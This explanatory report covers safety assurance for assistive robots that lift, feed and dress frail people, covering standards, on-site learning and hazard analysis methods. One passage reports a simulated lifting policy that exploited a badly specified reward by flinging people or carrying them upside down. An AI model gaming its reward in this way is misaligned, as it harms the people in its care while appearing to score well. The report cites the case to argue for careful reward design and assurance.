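# Safety assurance for learning robots that physically assist elderly and ill people

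## Robots that handle people, and what it means to assure them

A physically assistive robot is one whose task requires it to touch, hold, move or bear the weight of a person who needs help. These robots feed, dress, wash and lift people who are old, ill or disabled, or help them walk. The earliest feeding machines date from the 1970s, and for most of the time since, assistive robots have either followed preprogrammed movements or been steered by an operator. *On Healthcare Robots* (2021), a work on governing these machines, still described robots that help with everyday tasks as working under their operator's control. A growing number now run on controllers learned from data, and some of these can change after installation.

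Safety assurance means using argument and evidence to justify confidence that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. With most machines, the maker can test a design, freeze it and sell copies. That approach is harder to apply to a robot that lifts an ill person out of bed, because the person's condition varies from day to day and the robot's controller may change too.

### The machines

Feeding arms pick up food from a plate and bring it to the mouth. In *FEAST*, Jenamani, Silver and colleagues (2025) count only two commercial models still on sale, Obi and Neater Eater, both with pre-programmed movements. Their arm, FEAST, also holds a cup and wipes the mouth, and it can place food inside the mouth of someone who cannot lean forward.

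Robot arms that dress or bathe people must follow a moving body as they pull a sleeve over a limb or wipe skin with a cloth. In *Dressing in Motion* (2026), the robot pulls a garment up a seated participant's arm while the participant moves that arm, for instance to use a phone. *RABBIT* (2024) presents a bed-bathing robot arm, tested on 11 people, whose hardware and software both let it yield to pressure.

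Lifting and transfer robots bear a person's whole weight while moving them between bed and chair. *Into My Arms* (Miller, Almheiri and colleagues, 2026) traces them to Japanese machines of 2006 to 2015, which needed a carer alongside to lift the legs or make fine adjustments. Beijing Daily's *人形机器人展“武艺” 护理机器人亮“绝活”* (2026) describes a newer two-armed prototype with a 90 kg limit, which put its arms around a person sitting on a mock care bed and set them down in a chair.

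Walking and standing aids support part of the weight of someone who is still on their feet. The University of York's *Assistive robots in healthcare* describes one called CHIRON, a modular rig that hangs from the ceiling and helps frail older adults.

Powered exoskeletons are motorised frames that strap onto the body. Some, such as the HAL suit, reduce the strain on a carer's back (*Dual-arm Motion Generation for Repositioning Care based on Deep Predictive Learning*, 2024), while others support the wearer's legs. A 90-year-old who tried several at the Beijing event felt the support and hoped to give up his walking stick.

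The newest robots for physical care are humanoids. Shenzhen Daily's *Longhua company unveils humanoid caregiving robots* (2026) reports the launch of two, Tianshu and Tianji, for toileting, bathing, feeding, transferring, walking and dressing. General-purpose humanoids are also entering care from housework. According to heise online's *Humanoid robot Neo to help in households from 2026*, 1X priced its household robot Neo at about $20,000 and said that it would at first need remote human operators. Neo can carry about 25 kg, much less than an adult weighs. A humanoid can also trip, and ABC News' *A robot is helping an ailing couple stay in their home* (2026) notes that such a fall is dangerous to people with limited mobility.

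### When contact is the task

Factories have traditionally kept people away from dangerous robots by fencing off the robot arm and stopping it if someone opens the gate. Many home robots use a less strict form of this separation. *The Growing Need for Assistive Robots* (Stefanakos, 2026) describes a mobile robot that can fetch ingredients in a kitchen without touching anyone. It chooses routes away from people, asks anyone in its way to move aside, and pauses if no safe route remains.

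Software can also enforce distance. *Embodiment Meets Environment* (Wu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) uses a runtime safety filter, a separate piece of software that alters or blocks a controller's commands when they would break a stated limit. One of its sample rules keeps the robot's hand at least 30 cm from any person. That rule suits a robot chopping vegetables, but it would prevent a feeding arm from bringing food to a person's mouth.

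When a robot's job involves touching people, its safety depends on how hard, how fast, for how long and where on the body it touches them. The person also acts on the robot. Caleb-Solly's *Understanding Gaps in Standards, Regulations and Training Needs for Healthcare Professionals* lists hazards of standing and walking aids named by care experts, including some that a fence or a minimum distance would not address. A user may suddenly let go because the phone rings, or may want to stop but be unable to release the handles because of arthritis. The robot may also move faster than the user and pull them off their feet.

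### The terms of assurance

An invented patient, Mrs Barrow, makes the terms easier to remember. She is 82. A stroke has weakened one side of her body, her skin is thin, and she has mild dementia. Someone has to move her from bed to wheelchair four times a day, or 1,460 times a year, not counting the transfers back. Suppose a robot is to do this.

*Harm* is the injury, such as a tear in the skin of her forearm. A *hazard* is a potential source of harm, in this case the robot's hand sliding between her arm and the mattress. *Risk* combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. At her rate, one skin tear in every thousand transfers comes to between one and two a year. Dropping her onto the floor equally often would be a far greater risk, since a broken hip can be fatal at her age.

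A *safety function* is a function whose failure would raise the risk of harm, such as a limit on how hard the robot's arms may squeeze the person. Some safety functions need no computer. The fork holder on FEAST has a deliberate weak point that snaps under excessive force, leaving only the tip in the user's mouth, where the arm can no longer push on it.

A *safe state* is a condition the robot can enter after a fault without causing harm. For a feeding arm, holding still away from the face is usually enough, and FEAST enters such a state when someone presses an emergency button, a sensor fails, or the camera detects a head where there shouldn't be one. A safe state is harder to define for lifting. AIREC, the humanoid that Miller and colleagues used, halts when its balance leaves a set zone. That is sensible when it is holding a mannequin, but it would leave Mrs Barrow hanging above the floor.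 The safe state for lifting her might have to be a slow descent to the bed, which requires the motors to keep working after a fault.

*Assurance* means having good grounds for confidence that a robot is safe. If a robot is safe but nobody has good reason to think so, Mrs Barrow's nurse has no assurance. Force measurements and a record of successful transfers with people of similar build and frailty would begin to provide it. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. Mrs Barrow's might open with the claim that the robot is acceptably safe for moving her between a particular bed and a particular wheelchair, then support it with narrower claims about grip force, floor surface and power cuts, each supported by a test.

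Caleb-Solly says such a document has to demonstrate that its writers covered the potential hazards exhaustively, analysed the whole scope of operation, searched exhaustively for safety measures, and weighed the cost of each measure against its benefit. They can then claim to have reduced the risk "so far as is reasonably practicable". Being exhaustive is very hard in a bedroom, and Caleb-Solly acknowledges the difficulty, since data on the risks are scarce, the users are vulnerable, and the robots adapt over time.

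### Policies and how robots acquire them

A policy is the rule, often a neural network, that turns what a robot senses into what it does. The policy in *WAFFLE* (2025) is a learned model that determines only when a feeding arm should advance towards the mouth and when it should stop. Even this narrow policy caused a problem, because it stopped the arm when people opened their mouths in anticipation of the food. The developers therefore made the arm finish its movement once it came within 5 cm. AIREC's policy is much broader. Its inputs include joint positions, balance, and the distances between points on the robot and points on the person's body, and thirty times a second it outputs small changes to the positions of 35 joints.

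Such a rule is learned rather than written by hand. In one method, people demonstrate the task by steering the robot through it many times, and training adjusts the network until it reproduces what they did. This takes a lot of data. Wu and colleagues cite RT-1, a policy for handling objects, whose roughly 130,000 demonstrations took 17 months to collect. They add that most robot datasets come from places with no people in them, and that those who most need physical help are the least represented in the data. A policy trained on such data has had little chance to learn what a weak arm does when someone lifts it.

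The other way is trial and error, usually in simulation. The policy starts by trying random movements, and training strengthens those that earn a high score. Miller and colleagues ran 2,048 simulated scenes in parallel and got competitive results on bed-to-wheelchair transfers in about an hour. Their comparison runs show how much the learned behavior depends on the score. One version earned points for bringing its hands close to the simulated person and the person close to the wheelchair, but nothing in its score ruled out throwing the person. They trained this version five times on a longer transfer with an obstacle. In one run it carried the person upside down by the ankles, in two it launched the person into the air, in one it flipped the person through a full circle, and in one it succeeded.

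The researchers then guided the robot's whole body, added a suggested path, and rewarded transport only while the robot kept the person close. All five runs now carried the person in much the same way. The good behaviour therefore came from the designers' choice of what to reward, and harms that nobody thought to score, or that the simulator cannot represent, could still occur. Torn skin is an obvious candidate, because AIREC's simulated person is made of spheres and cylinders.

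Developers often combine training methods. The dressing policy in *Force-Modulated Visual Policy for Robot-Assisted Dressing with Arm Motions* (2025) learned from vision in simulation, then trained further on real camera and force data. A maker can freeze such a policy after training, test it and ship it, but assurance is a different problem when the robot keeps learning on site.

### Four forms of on-site learning

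On-site learning is any change in a robot's behaviour that comes from data collected or teaching given where people use the robot. The term covers such different practices that evidence for one may be useless for another.

The mildest form of learning is tuning a few settings to one person. *PARAssist* (2026) describes an earlier dressing robot that built a model of its user's movement limits and comfort zones while the user moved a restricted arm at random. FEAST has named settings, such as low, medium or high speed. If a user says the robot is too slow, a language model proposes a change, and a separate check rejects any value outside the permitted range. Since the makers fix the ranges beforehand, they can test the extremes before the robot feeds anyone.

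Teaching by a carer goes further because it adds something new. A nurse might show the robot how to support Mrs Barrow's weak arm during the lift, and there would be no list of permitted values to check the lesson against. Existing systems allow more limited teaching. FEAST's users can record a few examples of a gesture, such as a shake of the head, from which a language model writes a detector. This doesn't change the robot arm's movements, although a false detection could still start one at the wrong time. In *An Edge-Host-Cloud Architecture for Robot-Agnostic, Caregiver-in-the-Loop Personalized Cognitive Exercise* (2026), carers guide the content of mental exercises for people with dementia, with no physical handling.

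A maker can also retrain one shared policy on data from many homes and send the new version to every robot. *Learning while Deploying* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) did this with 16 two-armed robots running a vision-language-action model, a large network that takes in camera images and instructions and outputs movements. The robots reached an average success rate of 95% over eight tasks, including restocking groceries and making tea. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) pools the experience of 96 robots, which may run different versions of the policy. Neither fleet handled people. For Mrs Barrow, a 95% success rate would mean 73 failed transfers a year, and data from someone else's home could change how her robot behaves from one day to the next.

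Finally, a robot's behaviour can change through stored memory or instructions while its network stays the same. In *VLRLA*, Shi, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained an add-on that feeds a record of past attempts and their results into a robot's policy. It raised average success over the original model by 17.6 percentage points on simulated tasks seen in training and by 7.3 points on unfamiliar tasks. Memory can also hold a user's preferences. The system in *CarryOn* (2026) keeps these from one conversation to the next, and it followed revised preferences in 20 of 24 subtasks. Failing to follow a revised preference is an annoyance in sandwich-making, but it could cause an injury if the preference were "don't hold me under that shoulder". An inspector who compared the network before and after such a change would find no difference, so any check on this form of learning has to cover the memory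 too.

### Three sources of vulnerability

Mrs Barrow is easily hurt. A grip that a healthy volunteer would hardly notice may tear her skin, and because one side of her body is weak, she cannot brace herself or push the robot away. Frailty also changes which settings are safe. In interviews by Jenamani and colleagues, one person wanted the feeding arm to move as fast as it could for most of its path, while another, who had a breathing tube in the throat, had to eat slowly.

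Because of her dementia, she may agree to the lift in the morning and by the afternoon not remember what the machine is or why it is reaching for her. In law and medicine, *capacity* is the ability to understand, weigh and communicate a particular decision at the time it must be made, so a person can have it for some decisions but not others. Capacity affects physical safety as well as consent, because an emergency button protects only someone who remembers what it is for. Even a brief loss of attention matters. In a dressing experiment that Caleb-Solly reports, the garment got stuck or the dressing failed for 41% of users, always during a phase designed to overload them mentally.

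Mrs Barrow also depends on the help itself. Brenda Marquis, who uses a wheelchair and looks after a husband with dementia, told ABC News that she began to look into robots because the couple could not find enough home carers. One participant in the FEAST interviews had eaten with mechanical feeders for over 20 years, until the second one stopped working. For people who rely on such help, a breakdown is itself a harm, and refusing the robot may mean going without. Regular transfers help to prevent pressure injuries, the wounds that come from lying too long in one position. A robot that stopped at every doubtful sensor reading might never drop Mrs Barrow, but it could still injure her by leaving her in bed.

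## What the safety standards and product laws require

A company that wants to sell a robot for lifting Mrs Barrow must comply with product laws, but these mostly state general goals, such as protecting people from moving parts. Standards, written by committees of experts, supply the technical detail. They are usually voluntary, but following a recognised standard is often the easiest way to show that a product meets the law. The standard that comes closest to covering physically assistive robots is ISO 13482, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO).

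### What ISO 13482 covers

The current edition, ISO's *Robots and robotic devices* (2014), applies to "personal care robots" and describes three main types. Mobile servant robots move around to handle objects or exchange information. Physical assistant robots add to a person's abilities. Some, such as exoskeletons, fasten to the body, while the user can let go of others, such as powered walking aids. Person carrier robots transport people to a destination. The standard excludes medical devices, industrial robots and toys.

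In its note on walking aids, ISO treats letting go of the handles as the user's way to control or stop the machine. This does not help users whose arthritis prevents them from letting go, a hazard that Caleb-Solly lists.

Lifting someone out of bed does not clearly belong to any one type. BSI's *Robots at your service*, a consumer guide from the UK's national standards body, puts getting out of bed, bathing and dressing under personal assistance and lists transport separately. But a robot that lifts Mrs Barrow in its arms and rolls across the room is also transporting her to a destination. The distinction hardly matters under the 2014 edition of the standard, which covers both, but it matters a good deal under the planned second edition.

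The maker must deal with hazards in a set order. The first step is inherently safe design, which removes a hazard through the machine's shape, material or strength. On Mrs Barrow's robot, that might mean padded forearms with no gaps to catch her skin. The second step is protective measures, such as a limit on squeezing force. The last is information for the user, and the handbook must describe any remaining risk. ISO justifies this order by citing experience that built-in features are likely to keep working, whereas even good safeguards can fail and people may not follow instructions.

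This order is harder to follow for lifting. A feeding arm can have motors too weak to do much harm, but a robot that lifts an adult needs motors strong enough to injure that person. More of its safety therefore has to come from protective measures, many of which depend on sensors and software.

After taking these steps, the maker has to evaluate the remaining risk and prove that it is acceptable. The standard sets no general threshold for acceptable risk, because that depends on the application and the intended use. The maker designs its own method of estimating risk for each case, and must show that any figures it borrows are appropriate. To check the result, it can choose from eight methods, including practical tests, measurement, observation of the robot at work and examination of its software. The standard does not supply injury thresholds for collisions, because no complete and internationally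 recognised data existed in 2014. Two makers could therefore both follow the standard and choose different squeezing forces for the same patient.

### How reliable a safety function has to be

A force limit depends on the sensors, wiring and processors that enforce it. ISO 13482 determines how reliable these must be by following the approach of two general machinery standards, ISO 13849 and IEC 62061. (The IEC, or International Electrotechnical Commission, is ISO's counterpart for electrical technology.) ISO 13849 has five performance levels, from a to e, each with a range for the average chance of a dangerous failure per hour. At level d, the chance is between one in ten million and one in a million. Safety functions that control greater risks need higher levels.

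ISO's *Robotics* (2024), a draft of the second edition, breaks the decision into judgements about how severe the harm would be, how probable it is, and whether the person could avoid it. A binding annex covers the performance of safety functions. A person's ability to avoid harm depends heavily on how frail they are. A healthy volunteer can twist out of a grip that is getting too tight, but Mrs Barrow, who is weak on one side, may not be able to. The same force limit on the same robot may therefore need a higher level for her.

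If the limit meets level d and each transfer takes five minutes, her 1,460 transfers take about 122 hours a year, and the chance of a dangerous failure of the limit during them is at most about one in 8,000 a year. That is very reliable, but the figure covers only breakdowns of the safety function. It doesn't cover harm from a limit that someone set too high for thin skin, or from a policy that slides the robot's hand between her arm and the mattress while staying within every limit.

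*Safety Assessment Review of a Dressing Assistance Robot* criticises regulations for frequently recommending emergency stops, since a sudden stop could hurt someone whom the robot is dressing or helping to balance. But ISO's definition of a safe state requires only that the robot present no "impending hazard", so slowly lowering the person to the bed could count.

### Wrong decisions, frail users and changing robots

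For every design, the maker must look for hazards from wrong autonomous decisions and consider how users differ in knowledge, experience and physical condition. For assistant and carrier robots, it must also consider how well the machine fits different human bodies. These duties only require the maker to consider such matters, which it can do well or badly.

BSI says the requirements on decisions are meant to make wrong decisions less likely and to limit the harm they cause. In its example, a person carrier should make sure that its passenger is sitting correctly before it moves off, and should stop only where it is safe to get out. Engineers can write down such conditions beforehand and test them one by one, which is much harder with a policy as broad as AIREC's. *Safety Assessment Review* raises the same concern about standards in general, which are still written for robots whose actions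 are known and predictable, and may work less well as robots become less predictable.

ISO 13482 covers users "irrespective of age or capability", but it has little data on the frailest of them. In a footnote, ISO tells makers to consider whether another standard's figures for how fast parts of the body approach a machine suit the robot's intended users, "especially for elderly people and children". In 2014 ISO wrote that fuller figures for such groups were coming in a future edition. ISO kept the footnote in the draft ten years later.

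BSI notes that the standard does not cover ethical issues, so it sets no requirements for consent. A robot could lift Mrs Barrow after she had said no and still conform to the standard.

The 2014 text also reflects an older idea of how robots change. It defines the operator as the person designated to change settings and programs, and it mentions teaching as a typical use of manual mode, in which someone steers the robot directly. This could fit a nurse who shows the robot how to support a weak arm, but it fits poorly when a manufacturer retrains the robot's policy on data from other people's homes, or when the robot's memory builds up unnoticed.

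### The second edition

BSI's *ISO/PWI 13482*, the proposal to revise the standard, explains why a revision was needed. When the first edition came out, people had little real-world experience of service robots. The committee had paid too little attention to the features of particular robot types, and some requirements did not match the parts robot makers could buy. The revision was to draw on what several makers had learned while getting their robots certified.

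The draft covers all non-medical service robots, whether stationary, mobile or wearable, in homes and in professional use. This scope suits a table-mounted feeding arm, which fitted awkwardly into the three older types. The draft adds clauses on cyber security, data protection and robots that ride in lifts. It also gives much more space to wearable robots, including a clause on joint injuries caused when assistance pushes a limb beyond its range of motion.

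Frailty is hard to account for in a standard, as one of the new definitions shows. A "low-power wearable robot" is one that its user can overpower, so the same exoskeleton might meet the definition when worn by a warehouse worker but not when worn by the 90-year-old who tried several in Beijing.

The foreword of the 2024 draft also lists the removal of the person-carrier clauses among the main changes, and its scope states that it provides no requirements for transporting people with service robots. The final text could still differ. ISO's *Robotics* (2026), a separate working draft numbered 25874 on requirements common to industrial and service robots, goes further and excludes "transportation or lifting" of people.

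It is unclear how these standards apply to Mrs Barrow's robot. Its maker could argue that the second edition still applies because moving someone two metres from bed to wheelchair is assistance, as BSI's guide to the 2014 edition suggests. The draft does have a clause on staying stable while carrying loads, but a person being carried may faint or grab the bed rail, and the maker would have to work out those hazards without requirements written for them. Traditional patient hoists have their own standard, ISO 10535, but it was written for hoists and slings, not for a humanoid's arms.

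According to Robohub's *ISO to adopt nursing-care robot safety standards* (2013), ISO once planned to base global standards for nursing-care robots on criteria supplied by the Japanese government. Helping carers lift and move patients was to be one of the main functions covered.

ISO registered the final draft for formal approval on 24 July 2025. In June 2026 ISO still listed the draft as in the approval phase, so the 2014 edition remained current.

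### When the robot is a medical device

ISO 13482 applies only if the robot is not a medical device. EU law counts a product as a medical device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, such as compensating for an injury or disability, and the label, instructions and advertising are all evidence of that intention. Two identical robots that move people from bed to wheelchair can therefore fall under different laws. If one company advertises its robot as a convenience for anyone who finds it hard to get up, and another company's instructions describe transferring patients whom a stroke has left unable to stand, the first robot probably falls under machinery law and the second under the Medical Device Regulation, even though either could end up moving the same person.

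*Relevance of hazards in exoskeleton applications* places non-medical exoskeletons under machinery law and medical ones under medical device law. It adds that both laws cover so many products that they contain little about hazards specific to exoskeletons.

Makers of medical devices generally manage risk under ISO 14971. They identify hazards, estimate and reduce the risks, and may weigh the remaining risk against the medical benefit. They have to keep collecting information once the device is in use. In Mrs Barrow's case, the maker could weigh the skin tears that regular transfers might cause against the pressure injuries they prevent.

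IEC 80601-2-78, a 2019 standard cited in *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026), adds requirements for medical robots used for "rehabilitation, assessment, compensation or alleviation". Like other standards for medical electrical equipment, it covers basic safety and *essential performance*, which means any clinical function whose loss would itself create an unacceptable risk. Holding the patient up would surely qualify. A robot that went limp halfway through a transfer would fail to provide essential performance, even if it had touched the patient gently throughout.

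The two routes overlap. *Safety Assessment of Rehabilitation Robots* explains that a medical device that is also a machine must meet the essential health and safety requirements of EU machinery law as well, which describe some robot hazards more explicitly than the medical rules do. Makers can also borrow methods from ISO 13482, although the standard does not apply directly to medical robots.

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration regulates powered exoskeletons for paralysed or weakened legs through "special controls", conditions specific to one type of device. They include bench tests of durability, checks of the software and of any manual override, and a training programme. Clinical testing must also record adverse events, meaning unwanted medical occurrences whether or not the device caused them, and take account of how much supervision the wearer needs and on what terrain.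 These controls are far more specific than anything in ISO 14971, but they apply only to exoskeletons, so the maker of a robot that lifts patients in its arms could learn from them but could not rely on them for approval.

### Humanoids and other unfinished work

Cutting the power, the usual way to make a machine safe, creates a hazard with many humanoids because they fall over. The IEEE Humanoid Study Group, part of an engineers' association, spent 18 months looking for gaps like this in existing standards. Its report, *A Pathway Study For Future Humanoid Standards* (2025), covers classification, stability and interaction with people at length. Prather, in *The Future of Humanoid Standards*, presents the report as a roadmap for later standards and highlights its call for new tests of stability and of how robots fall.

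ISO is developing a standard, ISO 25785-1, for robots that must balance actively to stay upright. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots already in use, lists it as a committee draft, an early stage. Companies still sold about 7,000 full-size humanoids in 2025, according to International Federation of Robotics figures reported in LiveNews.co.nz's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026). The federation named safety standards among the obstacles to wider use.

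IEC 63310 (2025) gives performance criteria for robots that support older people's daily living in connected homes. Meeting such criteria doesn't guarantee safety, because a robot could do its job well on most days and still injure someone on another.

| Document | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 13482:2014 | Non-medical personal care robots, including person carriers | Current in June 2026; due for replacement |
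| ISO 13482, second edition | Non-medical service robots; no requirements for transporting people in the 2024 draft | Final draft awaiting approval in June 2026 |
| EU Machinery Regulation 2023/1230 | Machinery sold in the EU, including non-medical robots | Applies from 20 January 2027; replaces Directive 2006/42/EC |
| EU Medical Device Regulation 2017/745 | Products with a medical purpose | Has applied since May 2021 |
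| IEC 80601-2-78 | Medical robots for rehabilitation and related purposes | Published 2019 |
| IEC 63310 | Performance of assisted-living robots in connected homes | Published 2025 |
| ISO 25785-1 | Robots that balance actively | Committee draft |
| ISO 25874 | Requirements common to industrial and service robots; excludes lifting people | Working draft, April 2026 |

### Criticisms of ISO 13482

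Salvini, Paez Granados and Billard (2021), in *On the Safety of Mobile Robots Serving in Public Spaces*, argue that the 2014 edition of ISO 13482 cannot guarantee people's safety in public. They think it implicitly treats public places as having the same hazards as homes and offices, and lacks requirements to protect pedestrians and bystanders. They point to crowds, social norms about personal distance, and people who misbehave around robots. They would accept either an amendment or a new standard.

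The 2014 text does require makers to consider "other exposed persons" and people who suddenly jump in front of the robot. But a duty to consider bystanders is weaker than a duty to protect them, so the criticism is still largely valid. It also applies to some indoor settings. Mrs Barrow's bedroom is private, but if she lived in a care home, a confused neighbour might wander in during a lift and pull at the robot's arm.

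*Application of an adapted FMEA framework for robot-inclusivity of built environments* makes a related complaint, that robot standards seldom consider hazards posed by the building. This is slightly overstated for ISO 13482, which has clauses on environmental conditions and navigation errors and includes an instruction to consider unexpected floor surfaces. Makers still have to identify the hazards of a particular building themselves, such as a gap between a bed and a wall that is too narrow for the wheelchair.

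Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher at South Korea's Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, raises a more fundamental objection. In IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026), Lee argues that safety depends on the person as well as the machine, because the robot changes what the person does, which in turn changes what the robot senses and does next. If Mrs Barrow stiffens as the robot's arms approach, for example, the robot may grip her differently, which may frighten her more. Lee grants that ISO 13482 and its guidance recognise hazards such as unpredictability and wrong decisions, but finds no binding criteria, test methods or enforcement for hazards that arise from the interaction between person and robot.

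Factories restrict where and with whom a robot may work, but Lee rejects this approach for home robots. A robot that is safe only in standard rooms with healthy adults is not really a home robot, since home robots normally work around old people, visitors, pets and clutter.

The 2024 draft has a binding annex on how well safety functions must perform and an example of how to evaluate braking distance. ISO also issued a technical report on safety-related test methods for ISO 13482 in 2020 (ISO/TR 23482-1), and BSI describes a companion report that helps makers with little experience of risk assessment. IEEE Spectrum's introduction to the interview with Lee therefore goes too far in saying that the update sets no limits and proposes no testing methods. Enforcement is a job for regulators in any case. Lee's narrower point still holds, because a braking test doesn't show what happens when a frightened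 person stiffens in the machine's grip.

Lee also objects that the working groups writing the standard do not systematically include older adults, who are often the main intended users of care robots. Other people therefore decide whose way of walking counts as normal and how much risk is acceptable. BSI reports that consumer representatives helped to develop the 2014 edition. This is a partial answer, but a consumer representative need not be old or frail and is unlikely to have dementia.

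### What a certificate shows

Suppose Mrs Barrow's robot arrives with a certificate of conformity to ISO 13482. Certification to a standard is often voluntary and is separate from legal conformity assessment, the procedure that shows a product meets legal requirements. Depending on the product, the maker may carry out this assessment alone or have to involve an outside body. Certification can support the legal assessment.

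If the assessor did the job properly, the certificate is good evidence that the maker searched for hazards, tried to design them out before adding safeguards, and made the safety functions reliable enough for the risks it found. In the UK, according to BSI, a company that falsely claims to comply with the standard is guilty of misrepresentation, and a court may use the standard as a benchmark of good practice even against a company that never claimed to comply.

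The effect is stronger in the EU, where products that follow a standard cited in the *Official Journal* are presumed to conform to the corresponding law. A regulator can rebut this presumption, and it extends only to the legal requirements that the standard covers, so *Relevance of hazards in exoskeleton applications* overstates the effect when it calls compliance automatic. If the second edition appears without requirements for transporting people, following it will create no presumption that a robot carries people safely, and the maker will have to show that by other means.

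The certificate also applies to a particular robot under particular conditions. ISO 13482 assumes that people install and maintain the robot properly and use it as intended or in ways that the maker could reasonably foresee. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robots that run on learned models, argues that learned policies and the software that constrains them provide evidence about components, but the assessor has to examine whether the whole system conforms in its operating conditions. If someone installs a new policy, having a certified arm and a certified force sensor does not make the robot certified. The same problem arises whenever the policy changes on site, and the Machinery Regulation has specific provisions for safety functions that evolve through learning.

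For Mrs Barrow's nurse, the biggest limitation is probably that conformity is a judgement about the robot's design. ISO 13482 lets the maker decide, case by case, how to estimate risk and how much to accept, and the certificate doesn't have to include either decision. It also doesn't have to include how many people of Mrs Barrow's age and frailty the robot has lifted, or how many of them it has hurt.

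## Hazard analyses and safety cases for particular robots

ISO 13482 requires manufacturers to look for hazards but lets them choose the method. Analysts of assistive robots usually borrow a method from an older industry, apply it to a step-by-step plan of the task, and turn the hazards they find into design requirements. A safety case can then collect those requirements and the evidence that the robot meets them.

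### How analysts search for hazards

HAZOP, short for hazard and operability study, comes from the chemical process industries. A team takes a quantity such as temperature or flow and combines it with guide words such as "no", "more" and "reverse". For "reverse flow", the team considers what would happen if the product ran backwards through a pipe. For each deviation that makes sense, the team records possible causes, consequences and safeguards.

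SHARD (Software Hazard Analysis and Resolution in Design) adapts this to computer-controlled systems and uses five guide words. An analyst can apply them to the last step of Mrs Barrow's transfer, when the robot has lowered her into the wheelchair and must withdraw its arms.

| Guide word | Deviation | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | The arms stay where they are | She is stuck against the machine |
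| Commission | The arms withdraw while she is still in the air | She falls |
| Early | The arms withdraw before her hips reach the back of the seat | She slides forward onto the floor |
| Late | The arms withdraw minutes after she has settled | The pressure damages her skin |
| Value | The arms withdraw too fast | They drag on her sleeve and tear her skin |

The next step is to identify the causes. The arms might withdraw early because the robot treats a drop in load as a sign that she is seated, but the load also drops if she grabs the armrest with her good hand. One resulting requirement would be that the arms stay under her until seat sensors have registered her full weight towards the back of the seat for three seconds.

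STPA (Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis), developed by the engineer Nancy Leveson, is designed to identify how accidents can happen even when every part works as intended. Analysts draw the loop of commands and feedback between people and machines, then look for *unsafe control actions*, which are commands that a person or machine fails to give, gives when they aren't safe, gives at the wrong moment, or keeps up for the wrong length of time. They ask why a sensible person or a working machine might do this, and write a rule to prevent it.

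In the same step of the transfer, the nurse might press "release" while the wheelchair's brakes are off, so that the chair rolls away as the arms withdraw. A screen that reads "transfer complete" as soon as the arms reach their planned position could cause this mistake by leading the nurse to think that everything is ready. To prevent it, the robot would have to sense whether the brakes are on and keep holding the patient until they are. Because this hazard can occur with every part working, a search for broken parts would miss it.

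### A dressing robot

In *Safety Assessment Review of a Dressing Assistance Robot*, Delgado Bellamy and colleagues (2021) analysed the hazards of a two-armed Baxter robot that helps people put on garments such as jackets and surgical gowns. They used SHARD for the robot's errors and STPA for the user's. One researcher carried out the analyses and another judged how well the methods had worked.

The SHARD analysis applied the five guide words at 20 points in the dressing sequence and reported 105 hazards, although this gives only 100 combinations. The severity scale starts at "no hazard", so the total probably reflects the number of questions asked more than the number of dangers found. The main problems included communication delays, misread sensors, snagged garments, distracted users and interference from other people.

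STPA identified 41 hazards arising from user errors. In the more serious ones, the user lost their balance or got tangled in the garment, someone blocked the robot's arms, or the user moved suddenly, became confused or changed their mind. The two totals don't show which method is better, because each method covered a different half of the problem.

The researchers found that SHARD covered the software well but people only superficially, so they added STPA. Even together, the methods did not fully cover the timing of joint actions. They also missed harm to pets or relatives within the robot's reach, and effects that build up over months. An analyst who considers one dressing session at a time is unlikely to notice that too much help could make the user dependent. The researchers therefore suggest adding the guide word "periodically" and having a clinician assess the effects of repetition.

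The main drawback is the expert labour required. Engineers have to tailor the analysis by hand, and each additional illness, bystander or room multiplies the combinations to check until a complete analysis is no longer feasible.

The severity scale would also need changing for someone frail. It rates discomfort as low, a bruise or abrasion as medium, and a strain, sprain or incapacitating injury as high. On skin as thin as Mrs Barrow's, an abrasion could become an open wound.

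### MammoBot

X-ray breast screening requires patients to hold awkward positions. People with weak upper bodies may be unable to do this, and staff cannot hold them in place because of the radiation. MammoBot, a research prototype, supports the patient under the arms with two robot arms. Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues (2026) analysed it with SHARD and STPA in *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support*. They worked with radiographers, roboticists and lawyers, and consulted a spinal injuries charity.

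Their SHARD table covers 18 actions and decisions and has 77 entries, of which they rated 33 high, 19 medium, 11 low and 14 as an annoyance. With STPA they added 35 unsafe control actions by radiographers or patients, and rated 19 of them high. They also added seven common errors, such as trusting the automation too much. Many of the hazards came from bad timing or from misunderstanding what the system was doing, with no component at fault.

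The team rated seven of the 12 entries for acting too early as high, but only two of the 14 for acting too late: slow detection of a fault and slow response to a request to stop. These ratings are reasonable for a patient sitting in a wheelchair, for whom most delays mean only discomfort. But a delay could be dangerous for Mrs Barrow, hanging in a robot's arms, so the maker of a lifting robot could not simply copy them.

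The analyses led the team to tighten all 19 of the original requirements and add eight new ones. MammoBot was originally required to help position the patient to within 5 mm. It may now do so only after the patient's posture has been stable for a minimum time. Under the new requirements, no single button press or command may start a movement, an X-ray or the patient's release. After any interruption, the robot must recheck the patient's posture, the planned path and whether the patient is ready.

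Another new requirement is that patients confirm they have understood critical instructions before the next step. This suits someone who meets the robot once every three years, but Mrs Barrow would have to confirm the same instructions several times a day. Because of her dementia, she might also say yes without understanding them.

### Imagined hazards and missing rates

*Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* (Guiochet, 2016) applies HAZOP to diagrams in UML, a standard notation for software design. One of its test cases was MIRAS, a robotic walker that helps people in elderly care centres to stand up, walk and sit down. In less than half a person-month, a single analyst considered 317 deviations from the conditions for using the robot and 676 from the exchanges between robot and patient, and reduced them to 16 hazards.

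The analysis found every hazard that an earlier workshop of experts had identified, and new ones such as the robot obstructing medical staff during an emergency. This is encouraging, but the workshop's hazards were also imagined, not taken from a record of accidents. Guiochet accepts that no single technique finds every hazard. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *1.1 Identifying hazards* says that nobody can prove a list complete, so confidence has to depend on how people searched. Even a long list would deserve less trust if it was written without a nurse who has moved people like Mrs Barrow. Analysts can also extend the search to ethical harms, as *EHAZOP* (2024) does for an assistive robot.

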